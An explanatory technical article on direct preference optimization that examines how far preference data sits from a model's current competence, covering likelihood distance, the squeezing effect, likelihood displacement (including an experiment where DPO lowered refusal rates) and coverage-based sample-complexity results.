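# How far preference data should sit from a learner's current competence

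## Ways to measure the distance between a model and its preference data

Preference learning trains a language model on comparisons. A judge, either a person or another model, reads two responses to the same prompt and marks one as better, and training then makes the model more likely to write responses like the better one. Developers usually run this stage after supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. The responses can come from the model itself, a stronger model, a weaker one or a person, so the developer has to decide how far they should be from what the model can already do.

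Suppose a small model gives mediocre answers to questions about tax forms. Its developer could sample eight answers from it, have a judge pick a good one and a bad one, and train on that pair. Or the developer could get the good answer from a model thirty times the size. The small model already writes its own best answer occasionally, but that answer may not be very good. The large model's answer is better, but the small model might almost never write it.

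In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) writes that the developers of Tülu 3 and other datasets from late 2024 favoured including some responses from the model in training. In 2025, the teams behind two open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, independently chose instead to pair a better response from the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 model with a worse one from the 0.6-billion-parameter version. They reasoned that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

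Work on supervised fine-tuning suggests that how far training data should sit from a learner's competence depends on the learner. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025), small students tended to learn better from small teachers, and large students from large ones. Similarly, in *Capacity-Dependent Effects of Data Selection for Reasoning* (2026), training on responses that were improbable under the student moved a 3-billion-parameter student closer to its teacher but failed to do so for a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Neither result answers the question for preference learning, where the model also learns from a bad example and "far" could mean several things.

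### Policies, pairs and the DPO loss

Researchers call the model in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The policy π assigns a probability π(y|x) to each possible response y to a prompt x. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens (words or pieces of words), each conditional on the prompt and the tokens before it. The *reference policy* is a frozen copy of the starting model, and training penalizes the policy for moving away from it. A *preference pair* consists of two responses to the same prompt, a *chosen* response and a *rejected* one that was marked worse.

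To learn from such marks, one needs a model of how judges choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from 1952, which supposes that each response has a hidden reward r and that

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(y_1)}}{e^{r(y_1)} + e^{r(y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(y_1) - r(y_2)\big),$$

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give a coin flip, and a lead of 2 gives an 88% chance of winning. Only the difference counts. Two excellent responses with rewards 9 and 7 produce the same choices as two poor ones with rewards 3 and 1, so the marks alone carry no information about how good either response is.

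The older way to use these comparisons has two steps. A developer fits a *reward model*, a network that scores responses, by minimizing −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The KL divergence measures how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference policy's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty keeps the policy where the reward model is accurate and prevents it from collapsing onto a single high-scoring response.

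Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, removed the separate reward model. They started from a known result: the best policy for this objective multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Read backwards, the formula expresses the reward in terms of the policy, as β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term is the same for both responses in a pair, so it drops out of the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimization, or DPO:

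$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right),$$

averaged over all pairs, with y_c the chosen and y_r the rejected response. The loss falls when the chosen response gains on the rejected one relative to where the reference policy had them. It places no demand on the raw probabilities. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) points out, both responses may lose probability even while their ratio moves in the preferred direction.

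### A scale from on-policy to off-policy

*On-policy* data are responses sampled from the current policy or a very recent copy of it, and *off-policy* data come from any other source. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts even replayed responses from earlier versions of the policy as off-policy. Treating the two terms as ends of a scale is more useful for measuring distance.

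Systems that sample responses and update the model in parallel are close to the on-policy end, with some responses coming from a slightly outdated copy. *DORA* (2026), one such system, allows the policy in training to be at most K versions ahead of the one that wrote the response. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) kept training stable on responses up to 128 update steps old. Refreshing the sampling policy less often moves the data further off-policy. One scheme in *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026) switches to a newly trained policy for sampling every 400 batches. Shortening this period increases the scheme's advantage over never refreshing, but requires training more models. Responses from related models, such as others in the same family, are further off-policy than those from old copies, and responses from unrelated models and people are further still.

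A fixed dataset can become less on-policy during training. In standard DPO, the developer samples both responses from the reference policy, which is also where the policy starts, so the data are on-policy at the first update and become less so with every later one. *Offline* means only that the dataset is fixed, so it is not a synonym for off-policy. Instead of sampling new responses, developers often reuse public datasets, and the model that wrote those responses may be unavailable. When it was unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned the reference policy on the chosen responses before preference learning, to reduce the mismatch.

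### Four quantities

Where a response came from is only a rough guide to its distance. Four quantities do the job more exactly:

- **Likelihood distance** is the negative logarithm of the response's probability under the current policy. It is zero for a response the policy is certain to give and grows as the response becomes less probable.
- **Quality distance** is how much better or worse the response is than what the policy now produces on average.
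- **Pair gap** is the quality of the chosen response minus the quality of the rejected one.
- **Success rate** is the share of the policy's attempts at the prompt that succeed. It belongs to the prompt and the policy together, and no single response has one.

Suppose a policy can give only four responses to a prompt, and a judge scores each from 0 to 10. The probabilities and scores below are invented. The policy's average score is 0.70 × 5 + 0.20 × 7 + 0.09 × 2 + 0.01 × 9 = 5.17, and the last column shows each score relative to this average.

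| Response | Probability | Likelihood distance | Score | Quality distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.36 | 5 | −0.17 |
| B | 0.20 | 1.61 | 7 | +1.83 |
| C | 0.09 | 2.41 | 2 | −3.17 |
| D | 0.01 | 4.61 | 9 | +3.83 |

Response C is weak and improbable, B is good and fairly probable, and D is excellent and rare. So a large likelihood distance does not mean that a response is above the policy's level. Let a score of 6 count as success. B and D pass, and the success rate is 21%. (With the bar at 5 it would be 91%, so a success rate means little without its bar.) Now compare two pairs:

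| | B chosen over A | D chosen over B |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood distance, chosen and rejected | 1.61 and 0.36 | 4.61 and 1.61 |
| Quality distance, chosen and rejected | +1.83 and −0.17 | +3.83 and +1.83 |
| Pair gap | 2 | 2 |
| Success rate on the prompt | 21% | 21% |

The pair gap and the success rate are the same in both cases, but the pair of D and B lies much further from what the policy usually writes. Even its rejected response is better than the policy's usual output, so training on the pair lowers the probability of an improvement.

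The DPO loss does not reflect this difference at the start of training. The policy and reference policy are then the same, so both log-ratios are zero and each pair has a loss of log 2, about 0.69. The two updates can still differ in their effects, because the gradient depends on the probabilities. Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) objected to this equal treatment in *WPO*. Their method multiplies each pair's loss by the probabilities of its two responses under the current policy, to imitate on-policy sampling. In its simplest form, the weight is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14 for B over A and 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 for D over B, a factor of 70.

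Likelihood distance also limits how probable the KL-regularized objective will make a response. If the scores are treated as rewards and β is 1, the best policy gives B a probability of 0.54 and D only 0.20, although D has the higher reward. If β is 2, D gets less than 0.06, and the mediocre A remains the most probable response at 0.52.

Measuring distance by a response's source and by its likelihood can also give different results on real data. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice for Direct Preference Optimization*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used 2,000 prompts to test whether policies gave their own responses a higher probability than responses from a public dataset. Across three models at three points in training, the policy's own response was more probable in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons. Source therefore predicts likelihood distance well, but in up to 15.7% of comparisons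 the outside response was at least as probable.

Sun and colleagues also built off-policy pairs for Zephyr from responses written by Llama 3. A judge preferred these responses to the public dataset's chosen responses 58.8% of the time, after a correction for length, so their quality was higher. The two responses in each pair had nearly equal log-probabilities under Zephyr, as in pairs Zephyr had written itself. Classifying the pairs only by whether Zephyr wrote them would have missed both their higher quality and this similarity in log-probabilities.

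Choosing training data by its likelihood under the student can work better than taking it from the strongest available model. Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, collected correct solutions from many models and kept, for each problem, those with the highest probability under the student. A Mistral model with 7 billion parameters averaged 36.3 on coding and mathematics tests after training on these solutions, compared with 32.7 after training on solutions from the strongest model in the pool. The experiment used supervised fine-tuning without rejected responses, so it did not test preference pairs.

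Pair gap and quality are harder to separate, because the easiest way to widen a gap is to find a better chosen response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) suggests that much of the benefit usually credited to contrast comes from the chosen response alone. He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, show how to vary gap and quality separately. They scored responses on a scale of 0 to 9, taking half from the model in training and half from other models. They then varied the gap within pairs, the score of the chosen response and the mix of sources one at a time, keeping the distribution of gaps steady when they varied the other two.

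### Why likelihood is hard to measure over a long response

Real responses run to hundreds of tokens, and a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities. If one 200-token response has a typical token probability of 0.95 and another has 0.90, a reader would hardly find either one strange for the policy. Yet 0.95 to the power of 200 is about 1 in 28,500, while 0.90 to the power of 200 is about 1 in 1.4 billion, so the first response is about 50,000 times as probable. In general, if two policies differ by an average log-ratio of r per token, their probabilities for a response of T tokens differ by a factor of e^(Tr), as in *VESPO* (2026), a method for training on outdated samples.

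Weighting data by whole-response probability therefore lets a few responses dominate the rest. Huang and colleagues saw this with old samples, a small number of which dominated each update. Zhou and colleagues avoided it by averaging the log-probability over the tokens, which would return the two responses above to 0.95 and 0.90. However, *VESPO* notes that averaging can give the same weight to a short response slightly off the policy and a long one severely off it. *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes the choice as between an exact correction with high variance and a steadier one with bias.

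Likelihood distance also depends on how many answers a prompt allows. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over a thousand good poems, each has a likelihood distance of 6.9, more than the rare response D above, although all of them are on-policy. Zhou and colleagues found this problem in their own samples and rescaled each token's probability by the probability a sampled token would have at that point. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) instead averages the tokens' ranks among the student's options and their negative log-probabilities over the response, then divides the average rank by the average negative log-probability. A low ratio means that the text is improbable in absolute terms but its tokens still rank near the top of the student's options.

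Another objection to using raw probability to correct for off-policy data is that, according to *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a proper correction divides a response's probability under the current policy by its probability under the policy that wrote it. If the starting policy had written the four responses in the example, all of them, including D, would start with a weight of 1. This ratio tracks how much the policy has changed since the data were collected, whereas likelihood distance tracks how unusual a response is for the current policy. A rare response can therefore have a large likelihood distance and a ratio of 1.

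### Difficulty and help in human practice

Researchers who study how people learn movements have worked on a related problem for decades. They vary how much help a learner gets during practice and how hard the task is for someone at that skill level, which they call functional task difficulty. They then remove the help and, after a delay, test the learner on the same task or a changed one. These experiments are relevant to preference learning because they distinguish doing well in practice from lasting learning. Success rate is the measure that carries over most directly, because researchers can't calculate a person's probability of making a movement as they can a policy's probability of giving a response.

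## What one training step does with an unlikely response

Each training step changes the policy's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The gradient of the loss gives this direction. For DPO, the gradient is short enough to work out by hand, and it shows how likelihood distance affects training and why an unlikely rejected response can do more damage than an unlikely chosen one.

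### The DPO gradient and its weight

For one pair, write the DPO loss as −log σ(u), where u is β times the chosen response's log-ratio, log(π/π_ref), minus β times the rejected one's. The derivative of the loss with respect to u is −σ(−u). Only the policy's own log-probabilities depend on the parameters θ, so the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-u)\,\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_c|x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_r|x)\big].$$

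Each training step moves against the gradient, so it raises the chosen response's log-probability and lowers the rejected one's. The pair's weight, σ(−u), is close to 1 if the policy has moved towards the rejected response since training began, and close to 0 if it has moved far towards the chosen one. When Rafailov and colleagues left this weight out, the model degenerated.

At the first step u is zero, so every pair has a weight of one half, however likely the policy is to write either response. Later, the weights depend on how far the two probabilities have moved since the start, not on how low they are. The weights also fall slowly. If β is 0.1, the chosen response has to gain 22 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one before the weight drops to a tenth. If β is 0.01, the value Zhou and colleagues used, it has to gain 220. DPO can therefore keep pushing down a rejected response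 long after the policy has stopped producing it.

### How the softmax spreads a push

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each possible next token. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). Because the probabilities must sum to one, lowering one token's probability changes the probabilities of all the others.

We can treat the four responses from the earlier example as the options of a single softmax. A step of size η against option r lowers its logit by η(1 − p_r) and raises every other logit by η p_i, so the logits of the most likely other options rise most. The table shows steps of size 1, far larger than real ones. Response D had the highest score in the example, but the calculation uses only probabilities, so we can assume here that a judge rejected it.

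| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.090 | 0.010 |
| After a step against D | 0.803 | 0.139 | 0.056 | 0.002 |
| After a step against A | 0.595 | 0.280 | 0.113 | 0.012 |
| After a step towards D | 0.560 | 0.264 | 0.133 | 0.043 |

The step against D lowers D's probability by only 0.008 but raises A's by 0.103. Most of A's gain comes from B and C, although neither was rejected. The step against A lowers A's probability by 0.105 and raises the probability of all three alternatives.

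Ren and Sutherland (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, named the first pattern the squeezing effect. For a softmax classifier with fixed input features, they proved that a step against an option always lowers that option and always raises the most likely of the others. What happens to the rest depends on the starting distribution. For a small step, an option i other than r gains exactly when

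$$p_i + p_r > \sum_j p_j^2.$$

The right-hand side is 0.54 in the example. When D is rejected, the left-hand side is 0.21 for B and 0.10 for C, so both lose probability. When A is rejected, the left-hand side is at least 0.71, so every other option gains. The inequality also accounts for two tendencies that Ren and Sutherland describe. Squeezing is worse when the distribution is peaked, because the sum of squares is large. It is also worse when the rejected option is unlikely, because p_r is small. In a uniform distribution there is no squeezing, and the other options share the freed probability equally.

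The last row of the table shows that an unlikely *chosen* response has no such side effect. Training on D as the chosen response quadruples its probability and lowers A's, while B and C also gain. So the two responses in a pair need not be equally close to the policy, and as far as this mechanism goes, only the rejected one should be kept close.

DPO, however, pushes on both responses at once. If both are options of the same softmax, the chosen logit rises by η, the rejected logit falls by η, and the side effects on all other logits cancel exactly. A unit step for B over D would take A from 0.70 down to 0.52 and B up to 0.41, with no squeezing towards A. Real responses share a softmax only up to the first token where they differ. After that, the policy is predicting from two different texts, and the side effects cancel only partially. Ren and Sutherland acknowledge that their proof covers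 only the downward push, and they leave the interaction of the two pushes to later work. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether squeezing occurs in a language model.

### Tracking the lost probability in real models

Ren and Sutherland trained Pythia models of 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and two smaller Qwen models. They drew 5,000 examples from each of two public preference datasets, Anthropic-HH and UltraFeedback. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, of rephrasings of both, and of unrelated and random text.

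During DPO, the chosen response's log-probability typically rose at first and then fell, though always more slowly than the rejected response's. Rephrasings of the chosen response also became less probable, but more slowly than rephrasings of the rejected one, even though the model had trained on neither set of rephrasings. So the policy was learning to distinguish good responses from bad ones while almost every response the researchers tracked became less probable.

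To find where the probability had gone, Ren and Sutherland recorded the policy's most probable next token at each position in the chosen response. Over eight epochs (passes through the data), the summed log-probability of these tokens rose from −113 to −63. For comparison, supervised fine-tuning raised the log-probability of the chosen responses from −130 to −90. The most probable tokens need not form a good answer, or any answer, because each one continues the chosen text rather than the previous most probable token. They suggest that this rise in probability may explain why some models start repeating phrases after preference training. The falls were also steeper when the model had gone through more supervised fine-tuning before DPO, which fits the prediction about peaked distributions.

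Their counterintuitive remedy was to fine-tune the model on the rejected responses as well as the chosen ones before DPO. Like on-policy sampling, this brings the policy and the data closer together, but it does so by changing the policy instead of the data. The rejected responses become likely, so lowering their probability should cause less squeezing. The table gives the share of comparisons in which each judge preferred the resulting model to one trained in the usual way.

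| Epochs of DPO | ChatGPT as judge | Claude as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 47% |
| 2 | 65% | 52% |
| 4 | 69% | 60% |
| 6 | 67% | 54% |

The extra fine-tuning made the model slightly worse before DPO, as expected since it included bad answers, but better afterwards. It may not work for the reason given, however. Mouiche and Bahi (2026), in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, tested it on the smallest Pythia model with Anthropic-HH. The log-probability of the chosen responses fell by 12.2 units with the extra fine-tuning and 11.9 without it, while that of unrelated responses fell by 20.3 units with it and 27.6 without it. The extra fine-tuning therefore seems to reduce the drop for unrelated responses without preventing the drop for chosen ones.

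Yan, Miao and colleagues (2025) used a different method to reach a similar warning in *3D-Properties*. They differentiated the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities of the two responses and found that the derivative for the rejected response is π(y_c)/π(y_r) times as large as the one for the chosen response. If the chosen response has probability 0.20 and the rejected one 0.01, this factor is 20, and it grows without limit as the rejected response's probability approaches zero. The three Ds of the title refer to the effects they concluded would follow: the probability of rejected responses drops drastically, DPO degrades into merely suppressing them, and the freed probability disperses over responses that appear in no pair.

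The factor in this derivation depends on the choice of units, so the derivation proves less than it seems to. A policy learns by changing parameters, which act on logits. DPO's gradients with respect to the two responses' log-probabilities have the same magnitude, βσ(−u). If the rejected response becomes less likely while the chosen response's probability stays the same, u grows and this magnitude shrinks towards zero.

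Yan and colleagues' toy experiment is better evidence. They trained a small network to choose among ten responses to each of four prompts, with two of the ten never appearing in a pair. The chosen responses gained probability at first, then lost it to the two unseen ones. The researchers then varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 to represent on-policy responses and 0.02 to represent off-policy ones. When both responses in a pair started at 0.12, the best response peaked at about 0.6 and little probability leaked away. The network trained on the same few examples for up to 2,000 epochs, and the researchers say the effects are milder in real models. On-policy pairs also worked best when they trained language models on mathematics problems.

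The two accounts differ on whether the probability ends up on whatever the model already favours or scattered over unseen responses. Mouiche and Bahi's measurements support the first account. In their standard DPO run, the most probable outputs gained 5.9 units, while unrelated responses lost 27.6.

### Pairs that are too similar

On-policy pairs have a problem of their own, separate from squeezing. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response loses probability even as training widens its lead over the rejected one. This is benign if the probability goes to equally good responses, such as paraphrases, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

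They produced the catastrophic kind by training on a single prompt with one-word answers. When they trained the one-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No", averaged over ten runs, fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

The argument above implies that this is impossible, since both answers are options of the same softmax, but it assumes that each logit moves independently. In a language model, a token's logit is the inner product of that token's output vector and a hidden vector that summarizes the text so far. All tokens share the hidden vector, so changing it to separate the logits of two tokens also changes the logits of the others.

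Suppose, as a made-up example in two dimensions, that the output vectors are (1, 0) for "No", (1, 1) for "Never" and (−1, −1) for "Yes", with probabilities of 0.85, 0.05 and 0.10, and that a training step changes only the hidden vector. To favour "No" over "Never", the step moves the hidden vector by the difference between their output vectors, (0, −1). This lowers the logit of "Never" by 1, leaves that of "No" unchanged and raises that of "Yes" by 1. The new probabilities are 0.75 for "No", 0.02 for "Never" and 0.24 for "Yes". "No" has become more likely relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the probability of "Yes" has more than doubled. This happens because the vectors for "No" and "Never" have so much in common that the difference between them contains little of what makes "No" a negative answer.

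For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score that predicts the loss. Let S_c be the sum of the hidden vectors that the model produces along the chosen response, and S_r the same sum for the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle S_c, S_r \rangle - \lVert S_c \rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. The derivation simplifies a good deal by treating hidden vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, and by setting a series of coefficients to one because they are mostly positive in practice. The score still did well in tests. The researchers ranked the pairs in UltraFeedback by CHES and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores, and gained probability in the lowest-scoring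 group. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the losses.

None of the four quantities defined earlier measures this similarity. Pair gap comes closest, but it compares the two responses only by quality. Two responses could differ widely in quality and still be similar in this sense, for instance if one is a long correct proof and the other is the same proof with an error in one line.

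Razin and colleagues used DPO to try to make two models, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, refuse more unsafe requests. Both already refused most of them. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, so the pairs were on-policy. A judge model ranked refusals above non-refusals, and a reward model broke ties. After training, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts had fallen from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly.

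The harm came from ties, pairs in which the model had either refused both times or not refused at all. For more than 70% of the prompts it had refused twice, so training raised the probability of one refusal and lowered that of a very similar one, and probability shifted to compliant responses. Training only on pairs of two non-refusals did the same harm.

Keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates instead of lowering them. Keeping up to 15% also worked, but beyond that the rates fell again. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals less than filtering did. The researchers also trained on human-labelled responses written by a range of other models. These off-policy pairs caused no displacement, and refusal rates did not fall. In this experiment, the harm came from the model's own data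 rather than the off-policy data, because the effect depended on the distance between the two responses in a pair.

### Weights, gates and filters

Developers can respond to these problems by changing the data, as Razin and colleagues did, or by changing how much each pair affects the update. WPO, a 2024 method, does the latter by weighting each pair by the probabilities of its two responses. Zhou and colleagues tested it on UltraFeedback, whose responses came from other models, and measured length-controlled win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2. The win rate rose from 20.6% with DPO to 24.4% with WPO for a Mistral model, and from 28.2% to 33.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

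They also tried weighting by the probability of only one response. Using only the rejected response worked about as well as using both, while using only the chosen response did worse than plain DPO in most settings. The squeezing account predicts this difference, and the test is fairly demanding because a general preference for familiar text would have favoured both versions.

Later methods act on the rejected response directly. Yan and colleagues gave it a smaller β than the chosen one. This helped up to a point, but when they held the chosen β at 0.1 and took the rejected β below 0.08, scores on a poem-writing task no longer improved consistently. Mouiche and Bahi's Gate-DPO reduces the push only for rejected responses that are already unlikely. It multiplies the rejected log-ratio by a gate

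$$g = \sigma\big(50\,(s - 0.10)\big),$$

where s is the response's typical token probability (the geometric mean). The gate is 0.92 when s is 0.15 and 0.08 when s is 0.05. The table shows how log-probabilities changed on the smallest Pythia model with Anthropic-HH. IPO and Cal-DPO are earlier variants of DPO that aim for a fixed target instead of an ever wider lead.

| Method | Chosen responses | Unrelated responses |
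|---|---|---|
| DPO | −11.9 | −27.6 |
| IPO | −1.0 | −7.8 |
| Cal-DPO | +1.0 | −3.0 |
| Gate-DPO | +1.2 | −1.4 |

DPO had the widest lead of chosen over rejected responses in this table, 14.5 units against 8.5 for Gate-DPO, so a wide lead is a poor sign of healthy training. But the gate may not have been essential, because Cal-DPO has no gate and also kept the chosen responses from falling.

In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) changed the optimizer but not the loss. They show that pushing down a response's probability magnifies the policy's errors fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Their method shifts the output layer slightly in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original parameters. This damps movement in the sharply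 curved directions and adds 2–3% to training time. The method raised a Mistral model's win rate from 19.0% to 23.1% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, but the gain on AlpacaEval 2 was under one point.

They also repeated the refusal experiment with Gemma. On held-out prompts, the refusal rate was 72% before training, 71% after DPO, 75% with their method, 78% with CHES filtering and 88% with both. Combining the two fixes helped more than either did alone, which suggests that they deal with partly different problems.

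Researchers do not yet agree on what causes displacement. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) attributes it to the lack of normalization in DPO's implicit reward and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence underlying DPO's loss. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) targets noisy pairs of similar responses and searches for small perturbations that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely.

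*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter-If You Train Them Right* (2026) argues for keeping the difficult pairs that others filter out. Its method, MixDPO, uses a curriculum, and with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model it outperformed two losses designed to prevent displacement. If that result holds more widely, some of the pairs that cause displacement also contain useful information.

### From one step to final performance

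A gradient shows which way probabilities move, but whether the movement is good depends on the quality of the responses that gain probability. In the four-response example, the step against D lowers the policy's average score from 5.17 to 5.12 because it squeezes probability towards A, a mediocre response. If A had scored 9, the same step would have raised the average from 7.97 to 8.33, even though the gradient would have been identical.

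This may be why DPO works as well as it does. Razin and colleagues point out that DPO has improved instruction following in many models, and infer that displacement there may often be benign. Plain DPO raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Zhou and colleagues' Mistral model from 9.5% to 20.6%, even though other models wrote all the responses in the preference pairs.

The size of the effects is also hard to predict from theory. Mouiche and Bahi found that under standard DPO on Anthropic-HH, chosen responses lost 11.9 units in the smallest Pythia model but only 0.06 in LLaMA-7B, and that on UltraFeedback the LLaMA model's chosen responses gained. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since a Qwen model of similar size to LLaMA-7B lost 6.2 units on Anthropic-HH. Training settings probably matter too. In Luo and colleagues' version of the refusal experiment, Gemma's refusal rate on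 the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 77.0%, whereas Razin and colleagues had seen the same model's rate fall to 54.8%.

Gradient analysis is more reliable for comparing pairs. It correctly predicted which groups of pairs would lower the chosen response's probability most, and that the likelihood of the rejected response would matter more than that of the chosen one. There is less evidence that limiting this drop in probability leads to better answers. Mouiche and Bahi compared actual responses to 30 prompts, and judges preferred those of the gated models 52% to 69% of the time. WPO improved Llama's win rates in conversation, but the model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was 72.0% after WPO, compared with 74.7% after DPO and 75.8% before any preference training.

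## How much a comparison teaches at different distances

A gradient describes a single update. To choose between data sources, a developer also needs to know how many comparisons it takes to bring the policy close to the best policy. That number depends on which responses each source tends to supply.

### Coverage

Coverage describes how well a source samples the responses that the best policy would give. The best policy, π*, is the one that maximizes the KL-regularized objective. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure the starting policy's coverage with the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities:

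$$C = \max_{x,\,y} \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}.$$

A high C means poor coverage. Informally, C is the number of responses one has to draw from the starting policy to get a high reward by chance.

In the four-response example with β = 1, the best policy raises the probability of the rare response D from 0.01 to 0.20, so C is 20. With β = 2, C is 5.5. With β = 0.5, the best policy gives D a probability of 0.72, so C is 72. A weaker penalty sets a more distant target, which the starting policy's samples cover less well.

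A comparison gives information only about the ways two responses differ. If nearly all of a policy's poems rhyme, for instance, comparing them reveals little about whether the judge likes rhyme. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a finer version of C. It describes each response by a list of numerical features and defines C as the smallest number such that the variance of any combination of features under the best policy is at most C times its variance under the sampling policy. This C is never larger than the maximum ratio of probabilities and can be much smaller.

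### Sampling once or sampling again

Kim and colleagues first proved a lower bound on the error of any learner whose pairs all come from the starting policy, whatever loss it uses. Their hard case has a single prompt, a target policy that spreads its probability almost evenly over the possible responses, and a starting policy that rarely gives some of them. After n comparisons, the learner's error is at least proportional to √(C/n), so reaching an error of ε takes on the order of C/ε² comparisons, and halving the error takes four times as much data.

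If a different model wrote the responses, C in this limit refers to that model's coverage. Learning from that model's responses would take fewer comparisons if it produced the best policy's responses more often than the current policy does, so the limit is not an argument against off-policy data in general.

In on-policy DPO, the learner trains on one batch of comparisons, samples the next batch from the updated policy, and repeats. Kim and colleagues showed that if the policy starts at distance r from the target, then after a batch of n comparisons its squared distance from the target is at most proportional to C(r)/n, where C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r. A policy closer to the target covers it better, so the next batch is more informative than the last.

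The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. All constants equal one, the starting distance is 3, the batch size is 400, and C(r) grows as e^(2r), the fastest growth possible in this setting.

| Comparisons so far | Error bound, new batches from the current policy | Error bound, all from the starting policy |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 800 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 1,200 | 0.057 | 0.58 |
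| 1,600 | 0.053 | 0.50 |

To reach 0.053 with samples from the starting policy alone, the learner would need about 144,000 comparisons. But the batches have to be large enough to guarantee progress. With batches of 25, the bound after the first update would be 4.0, worse than the starting distance of 3. The batch size also limits the final precision, so the bound stops improving near 1/√400, or 0.05.

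Kim and colleagues' main theorem has the same pattern. Once each batch exceeds a threshold set by the starting policy's coverage, the error falls exponentially with the number of rounds until it reaches a floor set by the batch size. In the total number of comparisons, C is multiplied by 1/ε² for a learner that samples only from the starting policy and by about ln(1/ε) for on-policy DPO. At ε = 0.01, these factors are 10,000 and 4.6, leaving constants aside.

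The saving is smaller than those two numbers suggest, because on-policy DPO still needs many comparisons to reach high precision. The number it needs is the larger of C ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R limits how far the target can be from the starting policy. With R = 5, C = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, the fixed sampler needs 100 million comparisons and on-policy DPO needs 250,000, a factor of 400 rather than 2,000. If C were only 25, both would need about 250,000, and fresh samples would bring no benefit. Fresh samples help most when the starting policy covers the target poorly.

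The same analysis suggests how to spread labels over training. Shrinking the distance r by a fixed proportion requires on the order of C(r)/r² labels in a batch. This number is large at the start, when coverage is poor, and at the end, when r is small. If C grows somewhat faster than r², the learner can use smaller batches in between, and the total number of labels is roughly the number in the first and last batches.

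### What the result assumes

The theorem covers linear softmax policies, which multiply the starting policy's probabilities by e^(θ·φ), where φ is a response's list of features. Training changes only θ in these policies, whereas training a language model also changes the features. The theorem assumes that the target policy belongs to this class, that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model with bounded rewards, and that every DPO update reaches the minimum of its loss. Because of the last assumption, the theorem doesn't account for the side effects of individual steps, such as squeezing.

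A further assumption is that every new batch gets labels drawn from the true preferences. But developers often label new samples with a reward model trained on the original preference data. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* points out that such labels cannot add information about what people prefer. It proves that if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences, and training finds the exact optimum, online and offline methods produce equally good policies.

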